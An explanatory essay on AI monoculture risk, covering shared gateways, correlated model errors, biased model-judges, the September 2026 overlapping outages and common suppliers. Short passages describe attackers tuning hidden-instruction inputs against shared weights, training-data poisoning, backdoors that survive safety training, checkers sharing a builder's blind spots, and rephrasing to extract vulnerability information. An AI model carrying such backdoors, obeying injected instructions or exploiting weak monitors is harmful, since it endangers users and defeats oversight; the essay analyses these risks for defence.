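A vendor can follow a shared format without installing the usual library for it. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them the official Python library of the French AI company Mistral. The attack did not affect LiteLLM, which connects its users to Mistral's models, because it had never installed that library. It sent requests to Mistral directly, using the same general-purpose web library that it used for other providers. That web library was also a shared dependency, and a flaw in it could have affected LiteLLM's connections to many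 providers at once.

### Many models behind one gateway

Companies often install a gateway to avoid depending on a single model. If OpenAI's service fails, the gateway can send the same request to Anthropic or Google. But every request now passes through the gateway, so it becomes a single point of failure for the company. Many companies install the same gateway, which also creates a monoculture.

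Suppose three providers are each unavailable 1% of the time, independently, and the gateway is unavailable 0.1% of the time. A company that uses one provider directly has about 88 hours of downtime a year. A company that uses all three through the gateway has less than 9. All three providers would be down together for only about half a minute a year, so almost all of the remaining downtime comes from the gateway, and adding a fourth provider would barely reduce it.

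The calculation assumes that the gateway fails independently of the providers, which may not be true. In September 2026, one large customer's LiteLLM gateways repeatedly ran out of memory, and thousands of requests failed. LiteLLM explained that a provider kept failing, so the gateway kept retrying. A function meant to hide passwords in the gateway's records made the record of those retries roughly double in size with each attempt. The fault was rare because it also required the loss of a separate data store, but it occurred while a provider was failing, which is when a company most needs its gateway.

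A gateway can also go wrong without stopping. For six days in July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM interfered with the caching of earlier text in certain requests to Anthropic's models, so customers paid again for text the models had already processed. The answers remained correct, but teams that reported the problem were spending two to three times as much per day. A backup provider does not help with a fault like this, because no failure triggers the gateway to switch.

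Key theft further weakens the case for gateways. A company that uses three providers through one gateway is better protected against a provider outage than a company with one provider, but a single break-in at the gateway can expose three accounts instead of one. A second gateway from a different vendor would cover an outage of the first, but if both held the same keys, attackers could steal them from either one.

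## Shared models

A gateway that switches between providers helps during an outage, but not when a model returns a wrong answer. Even if it did switch, the next provider's model might make the same mistake. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, but it is harder to measure whether models from different developers do too, and studies have produced conflicting results.

### A thousand copies of one model

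A model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer sets during training. Everyone who uses the same version of a hosted model uses the same weights. The weights determine how likely each possible answer to a given input is, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those likelihoods, so copies don't always give identical answers. Even fixing the random seed, the number that starts the draw, doesn't guarantee the same response to the same prompt (Willison, 2025). But if the weights make one answer 95% likely, about 950 of 1,000 copies will give it.

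Suppose a model misreads one unusual invoice layout 90% of the time and reads everything else correctly, and 1% of invoices have that layout. One copy fails on 0.9% of invoices. If two companies' agents receive the same invoice, both fail 0.81% of the time, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. The correlation between their failures is about 0.9, so a thousand copies reading the same invoice are equivalent to about 1.1 independent readers.

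Asking the model three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance of a wrong answer on that layout from 90% to 97%. On a layout that the model misreads only 10% of the time, the same vote would cut errors to about 3%. Voting corrects occasional errors but not consistent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wu and colleagues, who found that programs written by a single model varied less than those in its training data. Changing the prompt or the amount of randomness did not solve this.

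Two organizations that use the same model still give it different instructions, documents and tools. The furniture maker and the hospital also receive different invoices, so a weakness they share may cost one money in March and the other in October. They fail together only if something triggers the weakness in both at once, as when a large supplier sends all its customers a new invoice layout in the same week.

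Anthropic treats the sameness of copies as a reason for its own models to be cautious. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, discusses a model that finds evidence of a massive fraud by the company it is working for. One reason given for the model to hesitate before acting on its own is that it operates at scale, so its "errors can compound or be duplicated across conversations". A model that mistakes an innocent pattern in the books for fraud could accuse every company whose books contain that pattern, whereas an accountant with the same mistaken judgment would make one false accusation. The passage explains a design aim and doesn't measure how alike the copies' choices are.

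### Four routes to joint failure

#### The same mistakes

Organizations can share a model's mistakes even if they never receive the same input, because a model tends to repeat the same kinds of mistakes. Ghanem cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had vulnerabilities, and the models differed only slightly and made broadly the same coding errors. Two companies that let AI write their software could therefore have the same kind of flaw even if their programs share no code. A list of components would not reveal this, since the companies may have no installed components in common.

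#### The same weakness to malicious inputs

Attackers can deliberately search for inputs that make a shared model fail, whereas ordinary mistakes depend on chance. Suppose a model ignores hidden instructions in documents 9,999 times out of 10,000. This low failure rate offers less protection when an attacker can choose the wording. The attacker can open an account with the same provider, try many wordings in private, and send only a successful one to other customers. Because those customers' agents run on the same weights, it will probably work on many of them. The harm depends on what each agent has permission to do.

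Some malicious inputs also work on related models, such as two models that different companies have adapted from the same original. Unrelated models may share weaknesses too. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) found that severe conflicts between instructions made a varied set of models fail together about 4.3 times as often, with an uncertainty range of 3.4 to 5.9. Zinner cautions that the test did not measure how common such conflicts are in real use.

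#### A flaw planted in training

Models learn from large amounts of text and code, much of it from public websites where strangers can add material. Someone could poison this data by adding material that trains a model to behave badly. Ghanem describes an experiment in which a few crafted files caused a code-completion model to suggest insecure code, and the attackers could target a particular project. Another study that Ghanem cites found that poisoning web-scale training data was practical at modest cost.

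A planted flaw can also stay dormant until a trigger appears in the input. In another experiment that Ghanem cites, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert exploitable bugs when a trigger was present, and it kept doing so after safety training. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a flaw. If the trigger appears in one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has a 0.1% chance of including it. Whoever planted the flaw knows the trigger and can send it to every user of the model on the same day.

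Choosing a different developer offers only partial protection, because developers often train on the same public sources. A flaw in a model is also harder to repair than one like Log4Shell, which Apache could fix by correcting a few lines of code. A model's flawed behavior isn't contained in any particular line, so the developer may have to retrain the model or withdraw it.

#### An update that changes behavior for everyone

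A new version of a model can be better on average and still fail at tasks the old version handled correctly. Suppose the old version misread 2% of the furniture maker's invoices and the new one misreads 1%. The update might have fixed the errors on 1.5% of invoices while introducing new errors on another 0.5%. The clerk has learned to check the kinds of invoice the old version misread, but the new errors fall on invoices that nobody has needed to check for months. They appear on the same day at every company that receives the update.

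Developers can't easily predict which behaviors a training change will affect. Askell and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's experience, training a model in even a narrow behavior often has broad effects. In their example, teaching Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't serve the person, might also teach it that protecting itself matters more than helping. A developer that tested only emotional conversations after such a change would miss any effect on how the model handles invoices. Askell and colleagues also accept that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and they want people to be able to correct these "before they proliferate".

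Unlike the other three routes, such as a malicious email, an update goes out when the developer chooses. The developer can therefore release it in stages, as CrowdStrike now does with its content.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that different models' wrong answers were systematically correlated, and used the patterns to sort the models into groups. Two larger studies followed in 2025.

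#### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, which had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the agreement rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice.

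After adjusting for other differences, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on Helm. Agreement also rose with accuracy. The Helm estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

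Better models can still share fewer errors overall, because they are wrong less often. If two strong models are both wrong on 5% of questions and agree on 74% of those, they give the same wrong answer to 3.7% of all questions. Two weaker models that are both wrong on 20% and agree on 60% of those give the same wrong answer to 12%. A company that wants to minimize the total number of shared errors should therefore prefer the strong pair. But when one strong model does make a mistake, a second strong model is a poor way to detect it.

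Models sold by different companies can also be very similar. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 3,100 questions, or 22% of the total. They chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models, but agreement that close is hard to explain unless they have some common origin. A customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost none.

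In other cases, the question may explain the agreement. Some wrong options are plausible, so two models may choose the same one, as two students might. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer would also be counted as sharing an error, and this would happen more often with accurate models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Up to 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank the applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Part of this difference is reasonable, because some applicants suit the job less well and careful human recruiters would also agree about them. The simulation measures how much the models' decisions overlap, not how many of the shared rejections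 were mistakes.

#### Agreement beyond chance

Accurate models agree often simply because there is only one right answer. If two independent models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, they will give the same answer about 81% of the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), is

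(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.46 if the expected agreement is not rounded to 0.81. Zero means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means that they agree less often. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models choose different options, but their probabilities are nearly the same.

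Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency with a different measure, so the result doesn't depend on one formula. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and much stronger models have since replaced most of them. If the trend has continued, today's models are more alike than these figures suggest, but neither study can show whether it has.

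#### How difficulty can look like a shared flaw

Suppose two models answer 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Each model fails 10% of the easy questions and 90% of the hard ones. Within each group, one model's failure on a question does not change the chance that the other fails it.

| Questions | Wrong answers by each model | Both wrong | Both wrong if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
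| 100 easy | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 hard | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| All 200 | 100 | 82 | 50 |

Over all 200 questions, the two models fail together 82 times, compared with the 50 expected if their failures were independent, and the correlation between their failures is 0.64. The correlation is zero within both the easy questions and the hard ones. The overall correlation comes entirely from mixing the two kinds, an effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for human programmers. CAPA doesn't remove this effect. If each question has four options and the models choose among the wrong ones at random, CAPA for this pair is 0.32, even though the models share no flaws.

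Zinner tried to separate the two explanations. For a collection of 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA was 0.498. Zinner then used an item-response model, a method from research on exams, which gives the chance that a model with skill s answers a question correctly as

1/(1 + e^(−a(s − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model two units more skilled has an 88% chance. The residual is the difference between this prediction and the actual result. Two models' residuals are positively correlated if the models fail on the same questions more often than their skill and the questions' difficulty predict. The median correlation was −0.018, practically zero. Zinner concludes that most of the joint failure was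 consistent with shared difficulty and that high agreement alone is not evidence of a hidden monoculture.

Zinner's summary describes the result as a fall from 0.498 to −0.018, but these are different statistics (CAPA and the residual correlation), so the gap between them doesn't show how much of the agreement is due to difficulty. The result also doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' central finding, because a residual for joint failure records whether each model was right or wrong, whereas they measured which wrong answer the models chose.

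A deeper problem is that adjusting for difficulty can hide flaws that all the AI models share. Item-response models normally infer a question's difficulty from the test takers' results, and here the test takers were the AI models. If every AI model misread credit notes because all of them had learned from the same misleading web pages, the method would rate questions about credit notes as difficult, and the shared error would not show up in the residuals. A residual correlation near zero is therefore good evidence that particular pairs of models have no tie beyond what all the models have in common, but much weaker evidence that the whole group has no common flaw. To test for a common flaw, researchers would need a measure of difficulty from outside the group, such as how often trained people get the same questions wrong.

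The result is also limited because only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs, about 4%, had answered enough of the same questions to compare. Zinner therefore ran a second test in which ten endpoints, each a particular model reached through a particular provider, all answered the same 1,500 new questions. After the adjustment for difficulty, models from different families still showed a dependence of 0.068 (range 0.039 to 0.093), where zero means none. Even a small dependence like this can matter when many organizations are involved. The second test is more convincing than the larger one because every endpoint answered every question, but ten endpoints are a small sample of the market.

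#### Whether the developer's name predicts joint failure

Zinner also grouped models that tended to fail together and compared these groups with the models' developers. The adjusted Rand index is 1 if two groupings match perfectly and about 0 if they match no better than chance. The index was 0.012 for 127 models from six families in the large collection, and −0.071 for the ten endpoints. Knowing who made a model was therefore almost no help in predicting which others it would fail with.

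Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often. Average agreement rose by only a few percentage points, though, which is too little to divide models neatly by company. Zinner warns against concluding that the developer is irrelevant. The safer conclusion is that models from three developers may not provide three independent judgments, and a customer has to compare the models' failures directly to find out.

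Changing models can still help. Two tests contradicted Zinner's prediction that giving models different sources of evidence would do more to keep them from failing together than replacing one endpoint with another. But the replacements changed the whole endpoint, so the tests can't show how much of the benefit came from using a different developer.

For a company choosing a backup model, how often the two models fail together matters more than why. If both misread a credit note, the furniture maker pays the wrong amount whether credit notes are hard for every model or these two learned the same bad habit, so the unadjusted figures are the right ones for estimating that risk. The cause matters when the company decides what to do next. A third model may help if the two share a particular flaw, but if the document is hard for every model, the company probably needs a clerk or a clearer form.

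These measurements came from exam questions, not from agents doing a company's ordinary work. An exam question is marked on a single answer, while an agent takes many steps and can look things up. It may notice and correct an early mistake, or build on it. The studies show that different models often fail on the same exam questions, but the figures don't apply directly to work such as processing invoices.

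### When one model checks another

Companies often use a second model to check the first, since people can't read everything agents produce. Suppose the furniture maker's agent drafts 1,000 ledger entries, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker approves all the correct ones. If the checker misses 10% of the errors, it approves 910 entries, and 1.1% of those are wrong. If a checker that shares the first model's blind spots misses 60% of the errors, it approves 960 entries, and 6.3% of those are wrong. A manager who saw only the approval rates, 91% and 96%, might think the second checker was working better.

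*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organization Gradient Institute, makes this point about teams of agents. In a monoculture, "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration". The explainer advises treating unanimity on new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. That makes sense where competent people would disagree, but it would raise many false alarms on routine invoices, where good agents should agree. The explainer's evidence that models share errors comes from Kim and colleagues' results, so the same uncertainty about difficulty applies.

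Agents can also agree because they influence each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), the institute's longer report, distinguishes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models have the same weaknesses, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. The company can stop the checker from going along with the first agent's answer by hiding that answer until the checker has produced its own, but this does not remove a weakness that both agents had from the start.

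#### Judges that favor similar models

Goel and colleagues tested whether models used as judges give higher marks to models like themselves. They had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without access to the correct answers. A separate multiple-choice version of the questions gave each model's actual accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The marks rose with similarity, and the average correlation was 0.84.

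More accurate models might be more similar to a good judge and also deserve higher marks, which would create a correlation without any bias. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was weaker but remained for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. The order was the reverse on the multiple-choice version, where the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Written and multiple-choice answers aren't the same test, so the size of the error is uncertain, but the difference in format doesn't easily explain why all nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves.

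Kim and colleagues show how such an error arises even if the judge prefers no particular writing style. In their test, the judge graded other models using its own answers as the key. When its answer was wrong, it accepted the same mistake from another model and rejected the right answer. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against questions with known answers, because a judge that is reliable for one model may be unreliable for another.

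#### Building, defending and testing with the same model

In software, the same model may write a program, review it for weaknesses and then try to break into it. Ghanem expects the model to overlook flaws in its own code because it writes what it rates as likely to be right, and so tends to rate those flaws as normal when it reviews the code. Goel and colleagues' results on models used as judges fit this explanation, but Ghanem's broader claim about all three roles remains untested.

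Using a checker from another vendor removes only part of its overlap with the builder. Ghanem lists six things a builder and a checker can share: training data, the model they descend from, the developer's training methods, the surrounding software, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. A checker from another vendor is trained with different methods and may descend from a different model. But the two models usually still share much of their training data, and the company using them may also give both the same instructions and documents.

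A conventional program can be a better second check for the errors it covers. One that adds up the lines of an invoice calculates the total directly, so it won't repeat a model's habitual arithmetic mistakes. But it can't check whether the goods on the invoice are what the company ordered. And if the furniture maker's written rules contain the wrong tax rate, an agent that follows them and a checker that enforces them will both approve the wrong amount, whatever technology they use, so someone has to check the rules too.

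Standard tests of AI checkers can miss the overlap between the flaws a model introduces and the flaws it fails to detect. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, according to Ghanem. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. Planted flaws are only half of the test of independence that Ghanem proposes. A checker that missed 14% of planted flaws, as those systems did together, might miss anywhere from 14% to 40% of the flaws in code written by its own model.

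A weaker checker can therefore be the better choice. Suppose one checker finds 95% of planted flaws but only 60% of those the company's coding model produces, while another finds 80% of both. The first would score higher in most product comparisons, but it would miss twice as many of the flaws in the company's own code.

Ghanem points out that people also stop being an independent check if they read the machine's answer before forming a view. A clerk who sees "approved" at the top of an invoice may look at it less carefully. The furniture maker would learn more about its agents' shared mistakes if the clerk checked a random sample of invoices before seeing the agents' answers.

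## Rival providers that depend on the same suppliers

A second AI provider is a backup only if it keeps running when the first one fails. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble at the same time for at least half an hour, which should almost never happen if the three fail independently.

### The outages of September 3

Anthropic posted its first notice at 13:26 UTC, according to the copy in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The notice named the three newest Claude models, and Anthropic added several older ones 24 minutes later. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, said its own outage began at 13:30. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex failed for some users more than an hour later.

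| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:25 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at its Memphis data center |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Between 15:17 and 16:55 | A "routing error" |

The length of the overlap depends on when OpenAI's outage ended. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) counts 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's outage to Claude's recovery. But an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that a fix was in place by about 15:17, which would cut the overlap to 34 minutes. OpenAI's status page later recorded more errors, according to *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026), and the copy of the page's notices in *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (Pulsetic, 2026) shows the incident closing at 16:55.

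Some users also complained about Google's Gemini. Google did not confirm an outage, and its cloud service history showed no Gemini incident that day, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. As of September 4, no company had linked its outage to another's. People suggested a shared data center, a rush of users from the failed services to the remaining one, and coincidence. One cause might explain two of the outages and another the third.

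### Whether the Memphis data center explains it

Anthropic rents computers in Memphis from SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. In a filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX said Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. The research organization Epoch AI lists only Anthropic as a user of the first site (*Colossus 1*, 2026), and lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the code editor company Cursor as users of the second (*Colossus 2*, 2026).

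SpaceXAI didn't say which site failed, but the outage stopped Grok, which suggests it was the second site. Epoch AI lists only two outside users there, and SpaceXAI apologized to "partners". If the list is accurate and SpaceXAI meant more than one partner, the outage affected Anthropic. The start times, a few minutes apart, also fit this.

That still wouldn't show that Memphis caused Claude's outage. Anthropic might use the site mainly to train models and answer customers from elsewhere. It also relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, possibly because Anthropic moved its work to other data centers or because Claude's outage had a separate cause.

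The error messages don't show whether the data center was the cause. Claude's users saw "529 Overloaded" errors, according to the machine-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). A service can become overloaded either because requests increase or because machines go offline. Anthropic's own records could show which happened. If the errors began on requests sent to Memphis while other sites were working normally, the data center was the cause.

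OpenAI has no comparable connection to Memphis. Epoch AI doesn't list OpenAI at either site, and OpenAI's spokesperson described a routing error without mentioning an outside supplier. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

### How switching can overload the survivors

ITPro reports that some users of the social network X suspected a domino effect, in which people who had lost access to Claude and Grok crowded onto ChatGPT. Such an effect can happen between companies that share no supplier.

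Suppose three providers each receive 100 requests a second and can handle at most 130. If one fails and its users divide equally between the other two, each of those receives 150 requests a second, 20 more than it can handle. If one of them then fails too, the last provider receives all 300. The first failure can therefore take down all three services without any further error or bad update.

The danger depends on how many users move and how large the failed provider was. In this example, the survivors cope if no more than 60% of the displaced users switch. If all of them switched, but there were ten equal providers instead of three, one failure would add only 11% to each survivor's traffic. If they all switched from a provider with 60% of the market to two rivals with 20% each, the rivals' traffic would rise to two and a half times its usual level.

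Retries add to the load, because programs that resend each failed request twice can triple the number of requests an overloaded service receives. OpenAI noted in a report on another outage that retries had temporarily increased its traffic. Gateways that switch providers automatically could also make the surge more sudden, because they can all switch within seconds, while people take time to give up on one chatbot and open another.

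The same thing can happen inside one company. On July 14, 2026, OpenAI changed how it routed web traffic and unintentionally sent too much of it to a small share of its machines. This overloaded them, and for about 40 minutes some users couldn't load ChatGPT, although OpenAI had other machines available (OpenAI, 2026).

This makes backups hard to test. Ticong advises companies to temporarily remove their main model from a workflow and see whether staff can finish the task with the backup. This can expose missing permissions or instructions that work with only one model. But if the furniture maker switches its invoice agent from Claude to ChatGPT on an ordinary day, the extra requests barely add to OpenAI's load. The test can't show whether OpenAI would have enough capacity if every other Claude customer switched at the same time.

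#### Whether it happened on September 3

Most of the evidence suggests that users rushing to ChatGPT didn't cause its failure, although the timing is consistent with a rush, since ChatGPT failed well over an hour after Claude. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) records that users saw "404" errors, which normally mean that a server can't find the requested page. Misdirected traffic would explain these errors better than excess traffic would. OpenAI also reported a fix within 34 minutes, while Claude and Grok were still having problems and their users still had a reason to switch.

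In an earlier ChatGPT outage, Claude and Gemini had only minor spikes in traffic and mostly stayed up, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*. That outage is only a rough guide to September 3, when two services had failed, leaving fewer alternatives.

A routing error doesn't rule out a surge, because engineers might make such an error while redirecting traffic to cope with extra users. A sharp rise in OpenAI's traffic figures before 14:43 would support the domino theory, and ordinary traffic would almost rule it out.

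### How likely a coincidence was

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports figures from the two developers showing that, over 90 days, ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%. That is about 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude's website. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for an average of 11 minutes a year.

Those 11 minutes would not be spread evenly. Suppose that in every 90 days ChatGPT has four outages of two hours and Claude has four of three hours. By chance alone, an outage at one would overlap an outage at the other about once every six or seven years, typically for more than an hour. A long overlap between two providers is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. An overlap among three is stronger evidence, because if Grok's record were the same as Claude's, all three would be down at once by chance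 only about once in 850 years.

Three unrelated failures within the same few hours are hard to believe, but if the Memphis outage stopped both Grok and Claude, coincidence has to explain only ChatGPT's failure. With the same invented outage lengths, the chance of ChatGPT failing in those hours by coincidence is about 1%. The true figure is probably higher, because engineers change systems and users send requests mostly during working hours, so outages at different companies tend to happen at the same times of day.

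Outages have also become more common, so they have more chances to coincide. The monitoring company Ookla counted the days when user reports of problems with a service exceeded ten times its daily median. Across four major AI apps, the count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Ookla* (2026).

The companies' statements of September 3 and 4 confirm the Memphis outage only as the cause of Grok's failure. The contract and the timing make it a plausible cause of Claude's failure too, but Anthropic did not confirm it. The simplest reading of OpenAI's statement is that ChatGPT had a separate fault. Whatever the causes, a customer who had lost Claude and tried ChatGPT at 15:00 could use neither.

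### Confirmed failures further up the chain

OpenAI has traced another outage to a supplier. On July 23, 2026, ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API had errors over nearly seven hours. According to OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure provider began routine network maintenance, and its system mistakenly extended the work to devices carrying traffic in and out of whole regions. The system removed the routes that traffic needed, so requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they depended on failed.

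The provider reversed the change, but its automatic defenses against denial-of-service attacks, which try to swamp a network with traffic, then began dropping traffic in additional regions, causing a second wave of errors. The fault was never in OpenAI's models. Among other improvements, OpenAI plans to run more services in several regions, which helps when one region fails but helps less when a supplier's safeguards affect many.

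Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 shows how a small fault at a supplier can spread to many customers. It began with DynamoDB, a database service, in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. According to Amazon's report, quoted by Willison, two copies of a program were applying lists of network addresses. One copy was running late and replaced a new list with a much older one. The other then deleted the older list because it was out of date, which removed every address for the regional database. Willison put the disruption at 14.5 hours.

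Any company's software that looked up the database by its usual name would have found no address. Two AI providers running different models on different chips could still both have failed if each kept its customers' login details in that database. A shared supplier can cancel much of the benefit of a second provider even if it rarely fails. If ChatGPT and Claude both depended on a service that was down for one hour a year, that hour alone would be more than five times the 11 minutes of joint downtime expected from independent failures.

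### Losing a model that works perfectly

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Taking the models offline would also cut off American customers, whom the restriction did not cover.

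According to media reports that Roytburg cites, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found that Fable would give information about software vulnerabilities if they rephrased a question. They reported this to the White House, and the restriction followed. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal for any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that companies were using the same models to find flaws in their own software, so the withdrawal hurt defenders as well as attackers.

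Both withdrawn models were back in service by September 3, since Anthropic's notices of that date list them among the models with errors. Engineers could not end the withdrawal as they could an outage. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue its case, and customers had no repair time to plan around.

A second provider would have helped in June, because the order covered only Anthropic's models, but it might not help next time. Anthropic said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same information. If so, a rule based on what a model can do, applied evenly, would have removed several providers' models on the same day. Providers in one country depend on the same government, much as tenants depend on the same data center. A model from another country would avoid that risk but would depend on a different government.

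Replacing a model throughout an organization can also take months, even for a customer with the Pentagon's resources. The US Department of War broke with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and about three months later it said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models. It also announced that it would no longer depend on one provider.

An AI provider can also lose access to its own suppliers. Either side can end the agreements between SpaceX and Anthropic with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, also said it reserved the right to take back the computers if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, called this a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic, presumably with Musk deciding what counts as harm. The furniture maker's invoice agent could therefore slow down or stop if its model's developer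 has a dispute with the rival developer that owns the machines.

### Why customers cannot see the overlap

Each company in the chain between the furniture maker and the data centers normally knows little beyond the terms of its own contracts. Developers have commercial reasons to keep the rest private, and they may not want to publish the locations of their machines for security reasons.

OpenAI's detailed report on the July 23 outage didn't name the infrastructure provider, so a customer that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT couldn't tell from it whether Anthropic used the same provider. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told ITPro that when providers fail together without a clear common cause, businesses can't accurately judge how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely the failure is to recur.

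The Memphis arrangement is unusually visible because SpaceX described its agreements with Anthropic in an investor filing and Epoch AI studied the sites using satellite images and company disclosures. But a customer can't tell from a list of tenants whether Claude and Grok would fail together. The customer would also need to know how much of Claude's everyday work runs in Memphis and whether Anthropic has enough spare machines elsewhere to take it over. Both can change from week to week as a developer moves work between sites.

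A large customer might get some of this information by requiring it in a contract. But it would see only its own providers' answers, and two providers might name different cloud companies without knowing that both companies rent space in the same building. Finding that overlap requires someone who can compare many companies' suppliers, such as a regulator with a register of dependencies.

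## When many agents act the same way at once

In the failures described so far, a server stopped, an update contained a bug, or a model gave a wrong answer. Agents can also cause harm together when each one works as its owner intended. Suppose the furniture maker's agent also manages the company's cash and is told to move it if the company's bank looks weak. That is prudent for one company. But if the agents of 10,000 companies read the same worrying report and all move their money within a minute, the bank may run out of cash, even if it would have survived the report itself.

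A joint action would be sensible if one agent took it alone, and it does harm only because so many take it at once. Unlike a joint malfunction, in which many agents make the same mistake, it involves no bug to fix. Testing each agent separately won't reveal the danger, and adding a second AI provider won't help if its model would make the same decision.

Financial supervisors have begun to warn about AI agents acting in unison. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs, and raised concerns about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had warned in June that trading agents could amplify market swings if they reacted in unison, according to Constantin's *Bank of England's Breeden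 warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined the same danger in its November assessment, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These warnings are about what could happen, and the evidence on how it might happen comes mostly from simulations.

### How a sell-off feeds itself

Many investors limit their losses by following a rule to sell some of their shares after prices fall. One investor's sales lower prices only slightly, but if investors who hold a large part of the market follow the same rule, their combined sales can lower prices enough to trigger the rule again.

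Suppose each 1% fall makes these investors sell enough to lower prices by another 0.5%. If bad news takes 2% off the market, the first round of selling takes off another 1%, the next 0.5%, and so on, until the market is down about 4%. The initial fall is multiplied by

1/(1 − κ)

where κ is the further fall caused by each 1% fall, here 0.5. κ grows with the share of the market that follows the rule. If κ rises from 0.5 to 0.95, which is less than double, the multiplier rises from 2 to 20. At 1, the selling would never stop by itself, much as a worm keeps spreading once each infected machine infects at least one more.

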